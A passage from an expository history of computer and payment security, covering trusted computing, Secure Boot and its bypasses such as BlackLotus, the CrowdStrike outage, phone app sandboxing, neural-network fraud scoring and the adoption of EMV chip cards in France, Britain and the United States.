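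Arbaugh and colleagues estimated that the checks would add only 0.17 seconds to the start-up time of a computer with a 90 MHz Pentium processor, so speed does not explain why 15 years passed before ordinary computers had a similar defence. AEGIS required a modified BIOS, an extra card and an organisation to certify the keys. It also would not start a newly installed operating system, because the boot block would no longer match its signature. Arbaugh and colleagues presented this as a way to keep a computer's configuration fixed, but it would be a serious drawback for an owner who wanted to switch from Windows to Linux.

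### The dispute over trusted computing

In 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance. It designed a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, that records which programs start a computer. Unlike AEGIS, the chip does not block anything. Each stage sends it a hash of the next program, and the chip combines this with the value it already holds:

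new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

Software can add to this record but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every program in the sequence. The chip can *seal* a secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk, and release it only if the same programs have started. It can also sign the record so that another computer can check which software is running, which is called *remote attestation*.

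Microsoft's Palladium project, announced in 2002, would have used such a chip to support a small security kernel running beside Windows. A banking program could keep its secrets in memory that Windows could not read, so a virus that took over Windows could not read them either. The idea resembled the security kernel of 1972, but users would not have had to give up their existing software.

Critics objected that remote attestation could protect companies against a computer's owner. Without it, owners can replace or modify their software, and a distant website has no reliable way to detect the change. With attestation, a music shop could refuse to serve any computer without a player that prevents copying, and a bank could require a particular browser. The owner could not forge the chip's report, because the signing key never leaves the chip. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software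 movement, called this "treacherous computing" because other people would control the machine instead of its owner.

Ross Anderson worried most about competition. Rival companies can study a popular word processor's files and write a program that opens them. If the word processor sealed its files, no rival program could open them. Anderson gave the example of a law firm that had received protected documents from a thousand clients and might need permission from each of them to change its word processor. The software company could then raise its prices to just below what it would cost the firm to switch.

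Anderson also feared censorship. A company that could control documents remotely could delete them, and a court or government could order it to do so. People would still have the right to modify free software, but a modified version would have a different hash. Websites could reject it until somebody paid to certify it again, which might make using it impractical.

Supporters replied that owners could turn the chip off, and that it was poorly suited to copy protection because it was not designed to withstand physical attacks by its owner. The first reply is weak if banks, publishers and employers all require attestation, because an owner who turns the chip off loses access to their services. But the critics were describing what companies could do with the technology, and had no evidence yet that they would.

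In 2003 Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, proposed a compromise called "owner override", which would let an owner who was physically present make the chip report a different configuration. Malware could not press the necessary keys, so the chip would still help protect the owner, but outside companies could no longer use it to dictate which software people ran. The industry group did not adopt the proposal.

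Microsoft had dropped most of Palladium by 2005. The public criticism may have contributed, and software developers had also resisted rewriting their programs to use the protected side. One part survived in Windows Vista as BitLocker, which encrypts the disk and can use the chip to unlock it only if the start-up programs have not changed.

### Malware moves below Windows

Microsoft had meanwhile strengthened Windows itself. The 64-bit version of Vista loaded drivers, the programs that control hardware, into its kernel only if they had a valid digital signature. This made it harder for malware to hide in the kernel, where it could control the information a scanner received.

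Attackers responded by running their code before Windows loaded. In 2010 a version of the TDL4 malware infected the master boot record, the first code that a computer read from its disk. From there it interfered with the signature check while Windows was loading, so its unsigned driver could enter the kernel. Arbaugh and colleagues had described the underlying weakness 14 years earlier, but Microsoft now had a practical reason to address it, because attackers were using it to defeat a protection the company had already built.

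Manufacturers were also replacing the old BIOS with UEFI, a common standard for the software that starts a computer. Secure Boot depended on UEFI, and in 2011 the industry group responsible for the standard published the version of Secure Boot that Windows 8 would require.

### How Secure Boot manages its keys

Secure Boot's two lists, of trusted and untrusted programs, are useful only if malware cannot edit them. The firmware therefore accepts changes only from the holders of certain keys:

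| Item | Purpose | Who usually provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key | Authorises changes to the key exchange keys | The computer's manufacturer |
| Key exchange keys | Authorise changes to the two lists | Microsoft and the manufacturer |
| Allowed list | Holds trusted signing keys and the hashes of individual trusted programs | Microsoft and the manufacturer |
| Revoked list | Holds keys and hashes that the computer must reject | Mainly Microsoft, through updates |

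Suppose Microsoft discovers a dangerous flaw in a boot program it has signed. It adds the program's hash to the revoked list and signs the update with its private key. The firmware verifies this signature with the matching key exchange key and applies the update. It then blocks the program, even though the program's original signature is still valid.

When a Windows computer starts, the firmware checks the Windows boot manager. The boot manager checks the next loader, which checks the kernel and the first drivers. This is the same kind of chain as in AEGIS, but the Secure Boot standard does not require the firmware to fetch a replacement when a check fails.

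Windows 8 could also start an approved antivirus driver before other companies' drivers. Together with Secure Boot, this made it less likely that malware was already running when the scanner started.

An owner can remove the platform key, usually through the firmware's settings menu, and install new keys. This gives the owner control over the whole chain, but a computer that no longer trusts Microsoft's keys may fail to display anything if Microsoft signed the graphics card's firmware.

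### Windows 8 and the dispute over Linux

When Microsoft released Windows 8 in October 2012, it let manufacturers use the Windows 8 logo only if their computers had Secure Boot switched on. Microsoft could not order manufacturers to adopt the feature, but the large ones wanted the logo, so Secure Boot quickly became standard on new computers.

In September 2011, Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer at Red Hat, warned that if a computer with Secure Boot trusted only keys from Microsoft and the computer's manufacturer, it would not start an ordinary copy of Linux. Small Linux projects, unlike Microsoft, could not expect every manufacturer to include their keys. Microsoft replied that manufacturers would decide whether owners could turn Secure Boot off. This did not reassure critics, because manufacturers whose customers mostly used Windows had little reason to provide the option.

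Microsoft's published requirements largely settled the fear of vendor control for ordinary computers. Manufacturers of machines with Intel-compatible processors had to let owners turn Secure Boot off and install their own keys. On devices with ARM processors, mainly tablets at the time, manufacturers had to prevent owners from turning it off. The fear came true on those devices, but Microsoft had only a small share of the tablet market, which limited the effect on competition.

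Having to change firmware settings would still have discouraged many new Linux users. Developers therefore wrote a small program called *shim*, which Microsoft agreed to sign. Shim contains the public key of a Linux distributor, such as Red Hat or Ubuntu. The firmware checks Microsoft's signature on shim, and shim uses the distributor's key to check the next program. The distributor can then update its own software without asking Microsoft to sign every version. Owners can also add their own keys, but they must confirm the change at the keyboard during start-up, so malware cannot add one unnoticed.

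The main objection to Microsoft's signing service, which cost $99, was that Linux distributors now needed a competitor's approval for their systems to start easily on most new computers. Microsoft could also revoke a version of shim if someone found a serious flaw in it. Some distributors restricted what their users could load into the Linux kernel, because otherwise an attacker could have used a signed copy of Linux to start a tampered copy of Windows, and Microsoft might then have revoked the signature. In 2013 Hispalinux, a Spanish association of Linux users, complained to the European Commission that Secure Boot obstructed competition.

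## 2012 to 2026: why antivirus software outlived Secure Boot

Windows 8 brought Secure Boot to ordinary computers in 2012. It was also the first version of Windows to include a full antivirus scanner, Windows Defender, so Microsoft did not expect Secure Boot to make scanning unnecessary.

Secure Boot guarantees that the holder of a trusted key signed the start-up code and that nobody has changed it since. It does not guarantee that the code is free of flaws or check the programs that people run later. Suppose an employee opens an email attachment containing ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment to restore them. The ransomware will run even if the computer started with only approved code.

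Secure Boot and antivirus scanners each cover attacks that the other misses. Microsoft warns that standard antivirus software may be unable to detect a *bootkit*, malware that runs before the operating system loads.

### BlackLotus and the problem of revocation

In March 2023 the Slovak antivirus company ESET analysed BlackLotus, the first publicly known bootkit that could bypass Secure Boot even on a fully updated Windows 11 computer. Its seller had been advertising it on hacking forums for $5,000. *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023), on ESET's research blog WeLiveSecurity, explains how it worked.

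Once an attacker had administrator rights on a computer, BlackLotus installed an old copy of Microsoft's boot manager that had a valid signature and a known flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022, but the old version was not on the revoked list, so the firmware still accepted it. BlackLotus then used the flaw to add the attacker's key to the owner keys that shim trusts. Because it wrote the key directly during start-up, nobody had to confirm the change at the keyboard. From then on, the computer accepted the bootkit as properly signed, and the bootkit could disable Windows Defender.

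Microsoft could have prevented this by revoking the old boot managers, but revocation can stop legitimate computers and recovery discs from starting. The Windows updates of July 2024 included protections against this kind of bypass, but Microsoft left them off by default and advised organisations to test them first.

Space was also limited, since a typical computer has only 32 kilobytes for the revoked list. In 2020, blocking a flaw called BootHole in a boot program used by Linux took up 10 kilobytes, because Microsoft had to list 150 separate programs and three certificates. Developers have since added a way to revoke by version number, so one number can block every older version of a program.

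The revoked list has the weakness that Ranum criticised in antivirus software, because somebody has to find and list each dangerous program. The list is far shorter than a scanner's database, but a mistaken revocation can stop the whole computer from starting, while a scanner's false positive may block only one program. Microsoft therefore has a reason to revoke programs slowly, and attackers can use the delay.

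In 2026 ESET found 11 more signed programs that Microsoft should have revoked. All were old versions of shim, including one that Microsoft had signed for Finland's school-leaving examination board. According to WeLiveSecurity, an attacker could copy one onto almost any computer that trusted Microsoft's certificate for other companies' software, even if the computer had never run Linux. The old versions also ignored the version-number checks, which were introduced later. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, said several companies had customised shim and then failed to update it. Microsoft revoked all 11 in June 2026, four months after ESET reported them.

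*Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report which concluded that Secure Boot had been trivial to bypass for 13 of its 14 years. A shim that allowed the bypass existed throughout those 13 years, though criminals are not known to have used one for that long. An attacker needed control of the computer first, but could then have used any such shim they found without discovering a new flaw.

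### Keys marked "do not trust"

Poor handling of keys caused a different failure. Anyone with the private half of a computer's platform key can change which programs the computer trusts. American Megatrends, which writes firmware for many manufacturers, supplied sample platform keys for testing. Manufacturers were supposed to replace them, and some of the keys had "DO NOT TRUST" in their names.

Many manufacturers shipped the test keys anyway. The firmware security company Binarly disclosed the problem in *PKFail* (2024), after finding that the private half of one key had leaked. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) reports 813 affected products. According to Candid.Technology, the earliest affected firmware dated from May 2012, before Windows 8 went on sale, and the latest from June 2024.

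This problem was fairly easy to fix once manufacturers knew about it. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, found no affected devices among those released in the first months of 2025. Other keys are harder to replace. In 2023 criminals stole signing keys from the manufacturer MSI, including some for Boot Guard, an Intel feature that checks the firmware itself. The stolen Boot Guard keys affected 116 MSI devices. The information used to check these keys is fused into the hardware, so an ordinary update cannot easily change it.

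### The first certificates expire

Secure Boot stores its trusted public keys in *certificates*, files that identify a key's owner and give an expiry date. Nearly every Windows computer made between 2012 and 2023 relied on the same Microsoft certificates from 2011. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) lists their expiry dates:

| 2011 certificate | Purpose | Expired in 2026 |
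|---|---|---|
| Key exchange certificate | Authorises changes to the trusted and revoked lists | 24 June |
| Certificate for other companies' software | Verifies programs such as shim | 27 June |
| Windows certificate | Verifies the Windows boot loader | 19 October |

Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that computers without the replacement certificates still start normally and receive ordinary Windows updates. But they can no longer receive new revocations or boot manager fixes, so their protection weakens as people discover new flaws.

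Expiry did not block old, dangerous programs either. According to WeLiveSecurity, the firmware ignores the expiry date when it checks a signature. If it enforced the date, any computer still using an old boot manager would fail to start. The 11 old versions of shim would therefore have remained usable after 27 June if Microsoft had not revoked them.

Replacing the certificates was a large job. Most computers sold since 2024 already had the new ones, and Microsoft could update many others automatically, but some first needed new firmware from their manufacturer. Computers with unsupported versions of Windows would not get the new certificates, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft just issued a Secure Boot warning for 2026*. On 24 June, the first expiry date, Microsoft was still extending the update to more computers, as Clubic's *Votre PC Windows 11 pourrait enfin recevoir les nouveaux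 certificats Secure Boot* (2026) reported. In July it blocked the update on some models where installation had failed, according to Collins's *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (2026).

Secure Boot therefore needs continuing maintenance, as a scanner does. It needs fewer updates, but they can depend on Microsoft, the computer's manufacturer and compatible firmware, whereas an antivirus company can usually update its product alone.

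### "Antivirus is dead"

In May 2014 Brian Dye, a senior vice president at Symantec, told the *Wall Street Journal* that antivirus "is dead" and estimated that it caught 45% of attacks. AV-Test's 2010 figure of more than 90% is not comparable, because AV-Test's collection contained only malware that somebody had already found.

Dye was speaking mainly about business. He said Symantec no longer thought of antivirus as a moneymaker, and the company was preparing to sell services that find intruders after they get in. Schneier replied that scanners still stop the many unsophisticated attacks that reach everyone.

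Dye was partly right about the antivirus business. Windows now included a free scanner, so customers had less reason to buy a basic one. In 2019 Symantec sold its enterprise division to Broadcom for $10.7 billion, while its consumer division kept selling Norton.

But companies kept spending heavily on detection. Many bought *endpoint detection and response* products, which record what programs do on each computer and look for signs of an intrusion. Unlike the earlier behaviour monitors, these products send their warnings to trained staff, who often work for the seller. CrowdStrike, one of the largest sellers, increased its annual revenue from $481 million in the year to January 2020 to $3.95 billion in the year to January 2025.

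### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to organisations that provide essential services.

The update contained new rules for recognising attacks. One rule used 21 pieces of information, but CrowdStrike's program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing item, it read memory it should not have touched and crashed. An ordinary program that makes this mistake usually ends up crashing only itself, but this one ran in the Windows kernel, where such a mistake stops the whole computer. SecurityWeek blames inadequate testing for the crash, and the program's place in the kernel for the scale of the damage.

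CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix most of the computers that had already crashed. Windows loaded CrowdStrike's program early in each start-up, so many of these computers crashed again before they could download a correction. Staff often had to delete the faulty file by hand on each computer.

The program had a valid signature from Microsoft, which had tested it. The new rules were data that the program read, so CrowdStrike could send them out without another Microsoft test. Skipping that test allows a faster response to new attacks, but CrowdStrike had sent the rules to all its customers at once. If it had started with a small group, it could have caught the error before most computers received the rules.

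### Why security products ran in the kernel

A product in the kernel can monitor every attempt to open a file or start a program, and block it. It can also start before most malware and is harder for an intruder to switch off. A product outside the kernel depends on the operating system to provide this information and protection, and for many years Windows did not provide enough.

Competition law also influenced Microsoft's choices. In 2006 the company prevented other programs from modifying the kernel of 64-bit Windows Vista. Symantec and McAfee complained that this would weaken their products just as Microsoft was starting to compete with them. After discussions with the European Commission, Microsoft agreed to provide official ways for security products to work with the kernel. In 2009 it also promised the Commission that rival security products could use the same Windows interfaces as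 its own.

This promise required Microsoft to give rival security products the same access as its own, but it did not require that access to be in the kernel. Microsoft could have moved every security product out of the kernel, including Defender, if it had built an adequate alternative. It could not exclude its rivals while keeping Defender inside. After the CrowdStrike outage, however, a Microsoft spokesman said the promise had prevented the company from closing the kernel as Apple had done. Apple had begun moving security products out of the Mac's kernel in 2019.

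Microsoft released such an alternative, the Windows endpoint security platform, on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) explains that Windows now watches activity such as file access and program launches and notifies security products of relevant events, which they can block without running their own code in the kernel. If a product or one of its rules causes trouble during start-up, Windows has ways to recover.

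The platform's structure protects against failures of the detector. The platform follows the same principle as the security kernel of 1972, but it does not make malware easier to recognise.

The change will also take time. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release their first products for the platform by the end of 2026, while CrowdStrike, ESET and several others gave dates in 2027. Microsoft planned only a preview of Defender for early 2027. CrowdStrike described the platform as a way to "augment" its kernel protection, so some products may keep running code in the kernel as well as on the platform.

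### Phones started with stricter rules

Apple opened the iPhone's App Store in 2008, four years before Windows 8. Every app needed a signature that Apple accepted and ran in a *sandbox*, an isolated area that limited its access to other apps and their data. In the 1980s, Cohen had identified limits on sharing as one way to stop a virus. An iPhone app normally cannot change another app, so an ordinary file virus cannot spread.

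Google's Android, released the same year, also isolated apps but let users install them from outside Google's store. Developers sign Android apps with their own keys, so the signature proves that an update comes from the same developer but not that Google has approved it. Google also scans phones for harmful apps. Android therefore relies more on detection after installation than Apple, which does more of its checking beforehand.

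Apple's checks are fallible too. In 2015 Chinese developers unknowingly used XcodeGhost, a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools that added malicious code to their apps. Apple approved and signed thousands of these apps. The sandbox limited the damage because the malicious code had only the access each app already had.

Phone makers could impose these rules because there was little existing software to break. Microsoft tried something similar in 2012 with Windows RT, a version of Windows for tablets that accepted new programs only from Microsoft's store. It sold poorly, and Microsoft wrote off $900 million on its Surface RT tablets the following year. The rules were not the only reason, since the tablets' processors could not run most existing Windows programs anyway. Still, the failure shows how much buyers valued being able to run the software they already owned.

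Phone users gave up some freedom for the added safety. In 2019 Apple removed an app that people in Hong Kong used to track the police during protests, and iPhone owners had no other official way to install it. Developers had to pay Apple a commission of up to 30% on many sales. Since 2024, European Union law has required Apple to allow other app stores in the EU, although Apple still checks the apps for malware. On Android, some banking apps won't run if the owner has replaced the operating system, much as critics of trusted computing had feared.

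Isolation also makes it harder for owners to check their phones, because an iPhone app cannot scan the rest of the phone for malware. The Pegasus spyware entered iPhones through flaws in Apple's software, and its victims usually needed a warning from Apple or help from specialists to discover it.

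## 1992 to 2025: from fraud scores to chip cards

Payment cards had a simpler weakness than personal computers. A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so anyone who copies the data can make another working card. Banks first tried to detect payments made with copied cards, and most only later added a chip that is much harder to copy.

### Why a stripe is easy to copy

A card's magnetic stripe holds the card number, the expiry date and a verification code, which the bank calculates cryptographically when it makes the card. Sullivan explains in *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards* that the shop's terminal sends this code to the bank, which checks that it matches the number and date. A thief can't work out a valid code for an invented card. But the code never changes, so a thief can copy it with the rest of a real card's stripe.

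This takes only a computer and a device that reads and writes stripes. Thieves can put the stolen data on a gift card, which has no name on it for a cashier to check. They get the data by breaking into the computers of shops and payment companies, or by *skimming*, which means fitting hidden readers to petrol pumps and cash machines. In 2010 police in Las Vegas arrested a suspect accused of skimming more than 13,000 cards at petrol pumps.

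### How a fraud score works

A bank can close an account when the customer reports a missing card, but the owner of a copied card still has the original and may notice nothing until the next statement. Banks therefore began to look for suspicious payments themselves, at first with simple rules. Mellon Bank flagged any account with more than four payments in a day, according to American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*. Customers on holiday could easily trigger this rule. Mellon's staff investigated up to 1,000 flagged payments a day and found one fraud a week.

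In 1992 the San Diego company HNC launched Falcon, a system that gave each payment a fraud score. Falcon used a *neural network*, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. HNC had first used such networks to find tanks hidden among trees.

Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues, in *Fraud detection using predictive modeling*, HNC's patent, describe how the system works. It keeps a profile of each customer's habits, such as their usual monthly spending and the times of day when they shop. Once a profile is at least six months old, a monthly update gives the latest month a weight of one sixth:

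new average = 5/6 × old average + 1/6 × latest month

If a customer normally spends $600 a month and then spends $1,200, the average rises to $700.

When the customer makes a payment, the network combines the profile with details of that payment and of the previous seven days. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a function to the total:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

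Each layer of units feeds its outputs to the next, and the last layer produces the score. The layers let the network recognise combinations that a simple rule would miss. For example, a $500 purchase of electronics at midnight may be normal for one customer and very unusual for another.

HNC trained the network on past payments that banks had identified as honest or fraudulent. The training program compared each score with the correct answer and adjusted the weights to reduce the error. Because fraud was rare, HNC used every fraudulent account but only about ten honest accounts for each fraudulent one.

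The bank then chooses a threshold. If it calculates the score before approving a payment, it can refuse any payment that scores above the threshold. If it calculates scores only at the end of the day, it can still block the account, but it has already approved the suspicious payment.

Refusing an honest customer also has a cost, because the bank loses its fee and the customer may switch to another card. Let p be the probability of fraud, L the loss if the bank approves a fraudulent payment, and C the cost of refusing an honest one. Refusal saves money when:

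p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a bank loses $200 when it approves a fraudulent payment and $10 when it refuses an honest one. It should refuse any payment with a probability of fraud above 10/210, or about 4.8%, even though most payments just above that threshold are honest. This calculation leaves out the customer's inconvenience, which could be considerable. At Mellon, flagged accounts had stayed blocked for 11 days before an investigator took up the case.

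Mellon replaced its rules with a neural network from Nestor, a rival of HNC. The network flagged about 400 accounts a day, where the rules had flagged up to 1,000 payments, and found four frauds a day instead of one a week. The wait for an investigator fell to two days. But fraud was so rare that only about 1% of the flagged accounts were fraudulent.

Fraud scoring was also easy to adopt. A bank could install Falcon in one or two months without changing any cards or shop terminals. It cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and HNC and its customers said it usually paid for itself within a year. By 2001 HNC's products helped screen 85% of US credit card transactions, according to CU Times' *Major vendor now bids to throw neural net over money launderers* (2001).

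FICO's *Infographic* reports that fraud losses on US credit cards fell from 18 basis points (18 cents per $100 of payments) in 1992 to 5.2 in 2012. FICO now owns Falcon, so it has an interest in crediting the software, but it acknowledges that other security features and more careful customers also helped. The fall came before most American cards had chips, so banks had greatly reduced fraud without them.

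### How a chip proves that a card is genuine

Most chip cards follow a standard called EMV, after Europay, MasterCard and Visa, the companies that developed it in the 1990s. The chip contains a secret key that it shares with the bank and never reveals. *Unlinkability of an Improved Key Agreement Protocol for EMV 2nd Gen Payments* (2021) describes how the chip uses this key to authorise a payment. In simplified form, the process is:

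1. The terminal sends the chip the details of the payment, including the amount, the date and a random number.
2. The chip increases its transaction counter by one and combines the counter with its secret key to make a key for this payment.
3. The chip uses the new key to calculate a code from the payment details and the counter.
4. The terminal sends the details and the code to the bank, which repeats the calculation with its own copy of the secret key. If the results match, the code came from the genuine chip.

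In symbols:

payment key = derive(secret key, counter)

code = keyed hash(payment key, amount, date, random number, counter)

A thief who records the code can't reuse it, because the counter and random number will be different for the next payment, and can't calculate the next code without the secret key. The thief therefore can't copy a chip from skimmed data, as they could a stripe.

An offline terminal can't check this code, because only the bank has the other copy of the key. It can instead check a digital signature on the card. Cheaper chips store one fixed signature, which a criminal can copy to a counterfeit chip that accepts any PIN (a "yes card"). Better chips sign new data at each payment, so a criminal can't reuse an old signature.

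Anderson and Murdoch's *EMV* (2014) describes other weaknesses in EMV. A criminal with a stolen card could put a small device between the card and the terminal that made the card proceed as if the customer were signing, while signalling to the terminal that the PIN was correct. Some cash machines also used predictable "random" numbers, so someone who briefly had a card could collect codes to use later. Banks can fix or look for these flaws, whereas copying a magnetic stripe exploits the way it normally works.

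Even a perfect chip doesn't protect an online payment in which the customer only types the card number. It also can't stop a thief from using a stolen card in a shop that neither asks for a PIN nor checks the signature carefully. If the card also has a magnetic stripe, a thief can copy the stripe and use the copy wherever terminals still accept stripes.

### France adopts chips in the early 1990s

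French banks decided in 1990 to add a chip to their cards, and every card they issued from November 1992 had one, according to the cryptographer Jacques Stern. They used a French design because the EMV standard did not exist yet.

The banks guaranteed payment to shops that followed their rules, so they bore much of the loss from copied cards and could expect to recover some of the cost of chips. They also worked together, which reduced the risk that one bank would pay for chips that other banks' terminals could not read. BNP Paribas' *Smart cards, a French invention that revolutionised payments (2/2)* mentions a nationwide chip-card payment system in 1984.

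Fraud scores were less useful in France because many terminals approved payments without contacting the bank. In 2000, petrol and railway ticket machines still sent their data to a central computer only once a day, according to The Register's *France braces for smart card fraud onslaught* (2000). The bank could therefore score a payment only after the thief had left. A chip could check the PIN during the payment, without a telephone call.

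Terminals probably worked offline because telephone calls were expensive, but reliable figures are hard to find. Hughes (2016), in *The U.S. EMV Chip Card Migration*, notes that terminals check PINs offline where they have no connection or where telecommunications are expensive. In *Why the US Doesn't have Chip-and-PIN Credit Cards Yet* (2014), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin says he had heard that such costs explained much of the difference between Europe and the United States, but had not verified it.

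American Banker's *French card group sees fraud drop 45%* reports that French fraud losses fell from $65 million to $36 million in one year as the banks completed the change to chip cards. Counterfeiting fell by 78%, and fraud with lost or stolen cards by 29%. Remaining losses were 4 basis points, compared with 15 for Visa and MasterCard. In SC Media's *Advance commerce through innovation*, a MasterCard executive said that French fraud fell from 18 basis points to about 2 over the longer term. According to FICO, fraud on American credit cards started at the same level but had fallen only to 5.2 basis points twenty years later. The two countries may have measured fraud differently, but the comparison suggests that chips prevented fraud that scoring missed.

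The first French chips relied on a fixed signature, and by the late 1990s the key behind it was too short to be safe. In 1998 the engineer Serge Humpich broke it and bought Paris metro tickets with counterfeit cards. Stervinou (2015), in *Monitoring Payment Fraud*, recalls that the press and consumer groups then asked the central bank for an explanation. The forgeries worked only for small purchases without online authorisation, so the damage was limited, and French fraud was still about 2 basis points in 2000. The banks moved to EMV cards between 2003 and 2006.

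### Britain adds chips and PINs by 2006

According to Sullivan's *Can Smart Cards Reduce Payments Fraud and Identity Theft?*, British banks began introducing EMV cards in late 2003 and, from April 2006, required them for all payments in shops and withdrawals from cash machines. Customers now entered a PIN instead of signing for purchases.

Card crime was rising, and British terminals contacted the bank less often than American ones. British banks had usually paid when a criminal used a counterfeit card in a shop. To persuade shops to buy new terminals, they introduced a *liability shift*, a rule change that moves fraud losses to the party that has not adopted the safer technology. From January 2005, a shop could have to pay for fraud that chip and PIN would have prevented. Anderson and Murdoch write that when someone had entered the correct PIN, banks could blame the customer for being careless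 or dishonest. The change therefore helped banks by preventing some fraud and by making shops and customers pay for some of the rest.

Sullivan compares losses in 2004 and 2007. Losses from lost or stolen cards and from identity theft fell by 51%, because a thief now needed the PIN. But counterfeit losses rose by 11%, from £129.7 million to £144.3 million. Total losses rose by 6%, mainly because fraud in remote payments nearly doubled. The Kansas City Fed reports the same shift to remote fraud in many countries after they adopted chips.

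Counterfeiting increased because British cards still had stripes, and most chips also held a copy of the stripe's data. Customers had used their PINs only at cash machines, but now they also typed them into shop terminals. Criminals tampered with these terminals to record the card data and the PIN, then made stripe cards and withdrew cash. Counterfeit fraud took five years to fall back to its earlier level.

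Criminals also used copied stripes from British cards in countries without chip terminals, especially the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2016) explains that British banks later added a mark to the stripe showing that the card had a chip. If someone swiped a copy at a terminal that could read chips, the terminal would detect the mark and warn the shop. Terminals without chip readers gave no such warning, so British customers' protection from fraud still depended partly on equipment in other countries.

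### Why American banks waited

American banks had less need for a chip that worked offline because almost all their terminals had a live connection to the bank, which could refuse a cancelled card or a payment with a high fraud score. Bellovin argues that by about 1995 these online checks were cheap and worked well, so the banks were arguably right to keep the magnetic stripe.

Adopting chips first also had a disadvantage. Target, a retailer that issued its own credit cards, tried chips around 2004. Chip payments took longer, so its customers had to queue while its competitors' customers did not. Customers had little reason to ask for chips, because they were not liable for most fraud losses and few travelled abroad.

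A chip card cost $2 or more, according to Hughes, while a stripe card cost a few cents. The country had 1.2 billion payment cards in 2015, so the new cards alone would cost at least $2.4 billion. The Congressional Research Service puts the cost of the whole transition at $6 billion or more, and Digital Transactions' *EMV at 10* puts it at $10.5 billion, most of it for shops' equipment.

Sullivan (2011) estimates that card fraud lost banks and shops about $3.4 billion a year, of which banks paid 59% and shops the rest. Chip cards could have prevented only part of this fraud. Counterfeiting accounted for 41% of signature debit card fraud in 2010. If the share was similar for all cards, chips could have saved at most about $1.4 billion a year, and a $6 billion transition would have taken more than four years to pay for itself. This supports Bellovin's view that waiting was reasonable, at least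 while counterfeiting was less common.

The calculation changed as criminals learned to steal card data in bulk. In one break-in disclosed in 2009, they exposed the data of 130 million cards. As other countries adopted chips, criminals brought stolen data to the United States, where a copied magnetic stripe still worked. The United States had only a quarter of the world's card payments but about half of the fraud losses.

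Visa announced its plan for chip cards in August 2011, and the other large card networks followed by the end of 2012. The theft of card data from Target in late 2013 made the change more urgent, but the networks had already decided on it. The law professors Cooper and Zywicki see the timing as an efficient response to more capable criminals, and think a rule requiring PINs as well would probably have cost more than it saved.

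### The liability shift of October 2015

No American law required chips. The card networks instead changed who paid for counterfeit cards used in shops. Before October 2015 the bank that issued the card generally paid. Afterwards, the answer depended on both the card and the terminal:

| | Shop can read chips | Shop can read only stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Bank has issued a chip card | Bank pays | Shop pays |
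| Bank has issued only a stripe card | Bank pays | Bank pays |

Only one of the four cases changed, but the change gave both banks and shops a reason to act. A bank could move losses to shops by issuing chip cards, and a shop could move them back by installing a chip terminal. The change applied to petrol stations several years later because converting their pumps was expensive.

A shop that bought a chip terminal also needed a payment company to certify it. One supermarket chain in New York spent about $700,000 on new equipment before the deadline but was still waiting for certification in March 2016. Until the equipment was certified, the chain could have to pay for counterfeit fraud, just like a shop that had bought nothing. Visa later barred banks from passing the cost of counterfeit payments under $25 on to shops.

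Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, studied how shops' losses changed. A *chargeback* is a disputed payment that the bank takes back from the shop. They collected data from companies that process card payments, for the years to September 2014 and September 2016. The first year's sample covered just over 20% of Visa and MasterCard payments made without a PIN, and the second year's covered about 30%. The two samples came from partly different companies, so some of the change could reflect a different mix of shops.

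Shops' fraud losses on in-person payments rose from 1.02 to 6.88 basis points. The national fraud rate for stripe payments had not increased, so the new rule probably explains most of the rise. But losses also rose at petrol stations, where the rule did not yet apply, from 1.31 to 5.28 basis points. Criminals may have used copied stripes more intensively while they still could.

After the shift, shops lost 9.24 basis points to fraud on stripe payments and only 0.02 on chip payments. This gap overstates how much fraud chips stopped, because banks generally paid for fraud on chip payments. Federal Reserve figures for 2016, which include everyone's losses, show a much smaller difference. Credit card fraud was 12.2 basis points for chip payments and 16.0 for stripe payments, and debit card fraud was 2.71 for chip and 5.86 for stripe. These figures include fraud with stolen cards, which a chip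 without a PIN does not prevent.

Shops with higher losses on stripe payments tended to adopt chips faster. Grocery, food and drug stores lost 12.56 basis points on stripe payments, and chips already accounted for 46% of their in-person sales. Restaurants lost 2.99 basis points, and their chip share was 13%. This is consistent with the liability shift having worked, although large chains may also have received certification sooner than small restaurants.

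### Why counterfeit fraud persisted

By 2022, chips accounted for nearly 90% of in-person payments with credit cards and non-prepaid debit cards, up from less than 5% in 2015. In a February 2025 Kansas City Fed briefing, Hayashi examined whether fraud on those debit cards had fallen.

Hayashi distinguished two kinds of debit network. *Dual-message* networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, send one message to approve a payment and another to settle it, and their customers traditionally signed. *Single-message* networks, such as STAR and NYCE, grew out of cash-machine networks and do both in one message, usually with a PIN. The data came from Federal Reserve reports on large debit card issuers, published every two years. The rates are approximate because the reports did not show how much of these issuers' business was in person, and Hayashi assumed the share was the same as in the whole industry.

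| Fraud rate, in basis points | 2015 | 2021 | France and Australia, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit, dual-message | 9.0 | 9.1 | About 0.1 |
| Counterfeit, single-message | 3.2 | 1.7 | About 0.1 |
| Lost or stolen, dual-message | 1.6 | 4.5 | Less than 1 |
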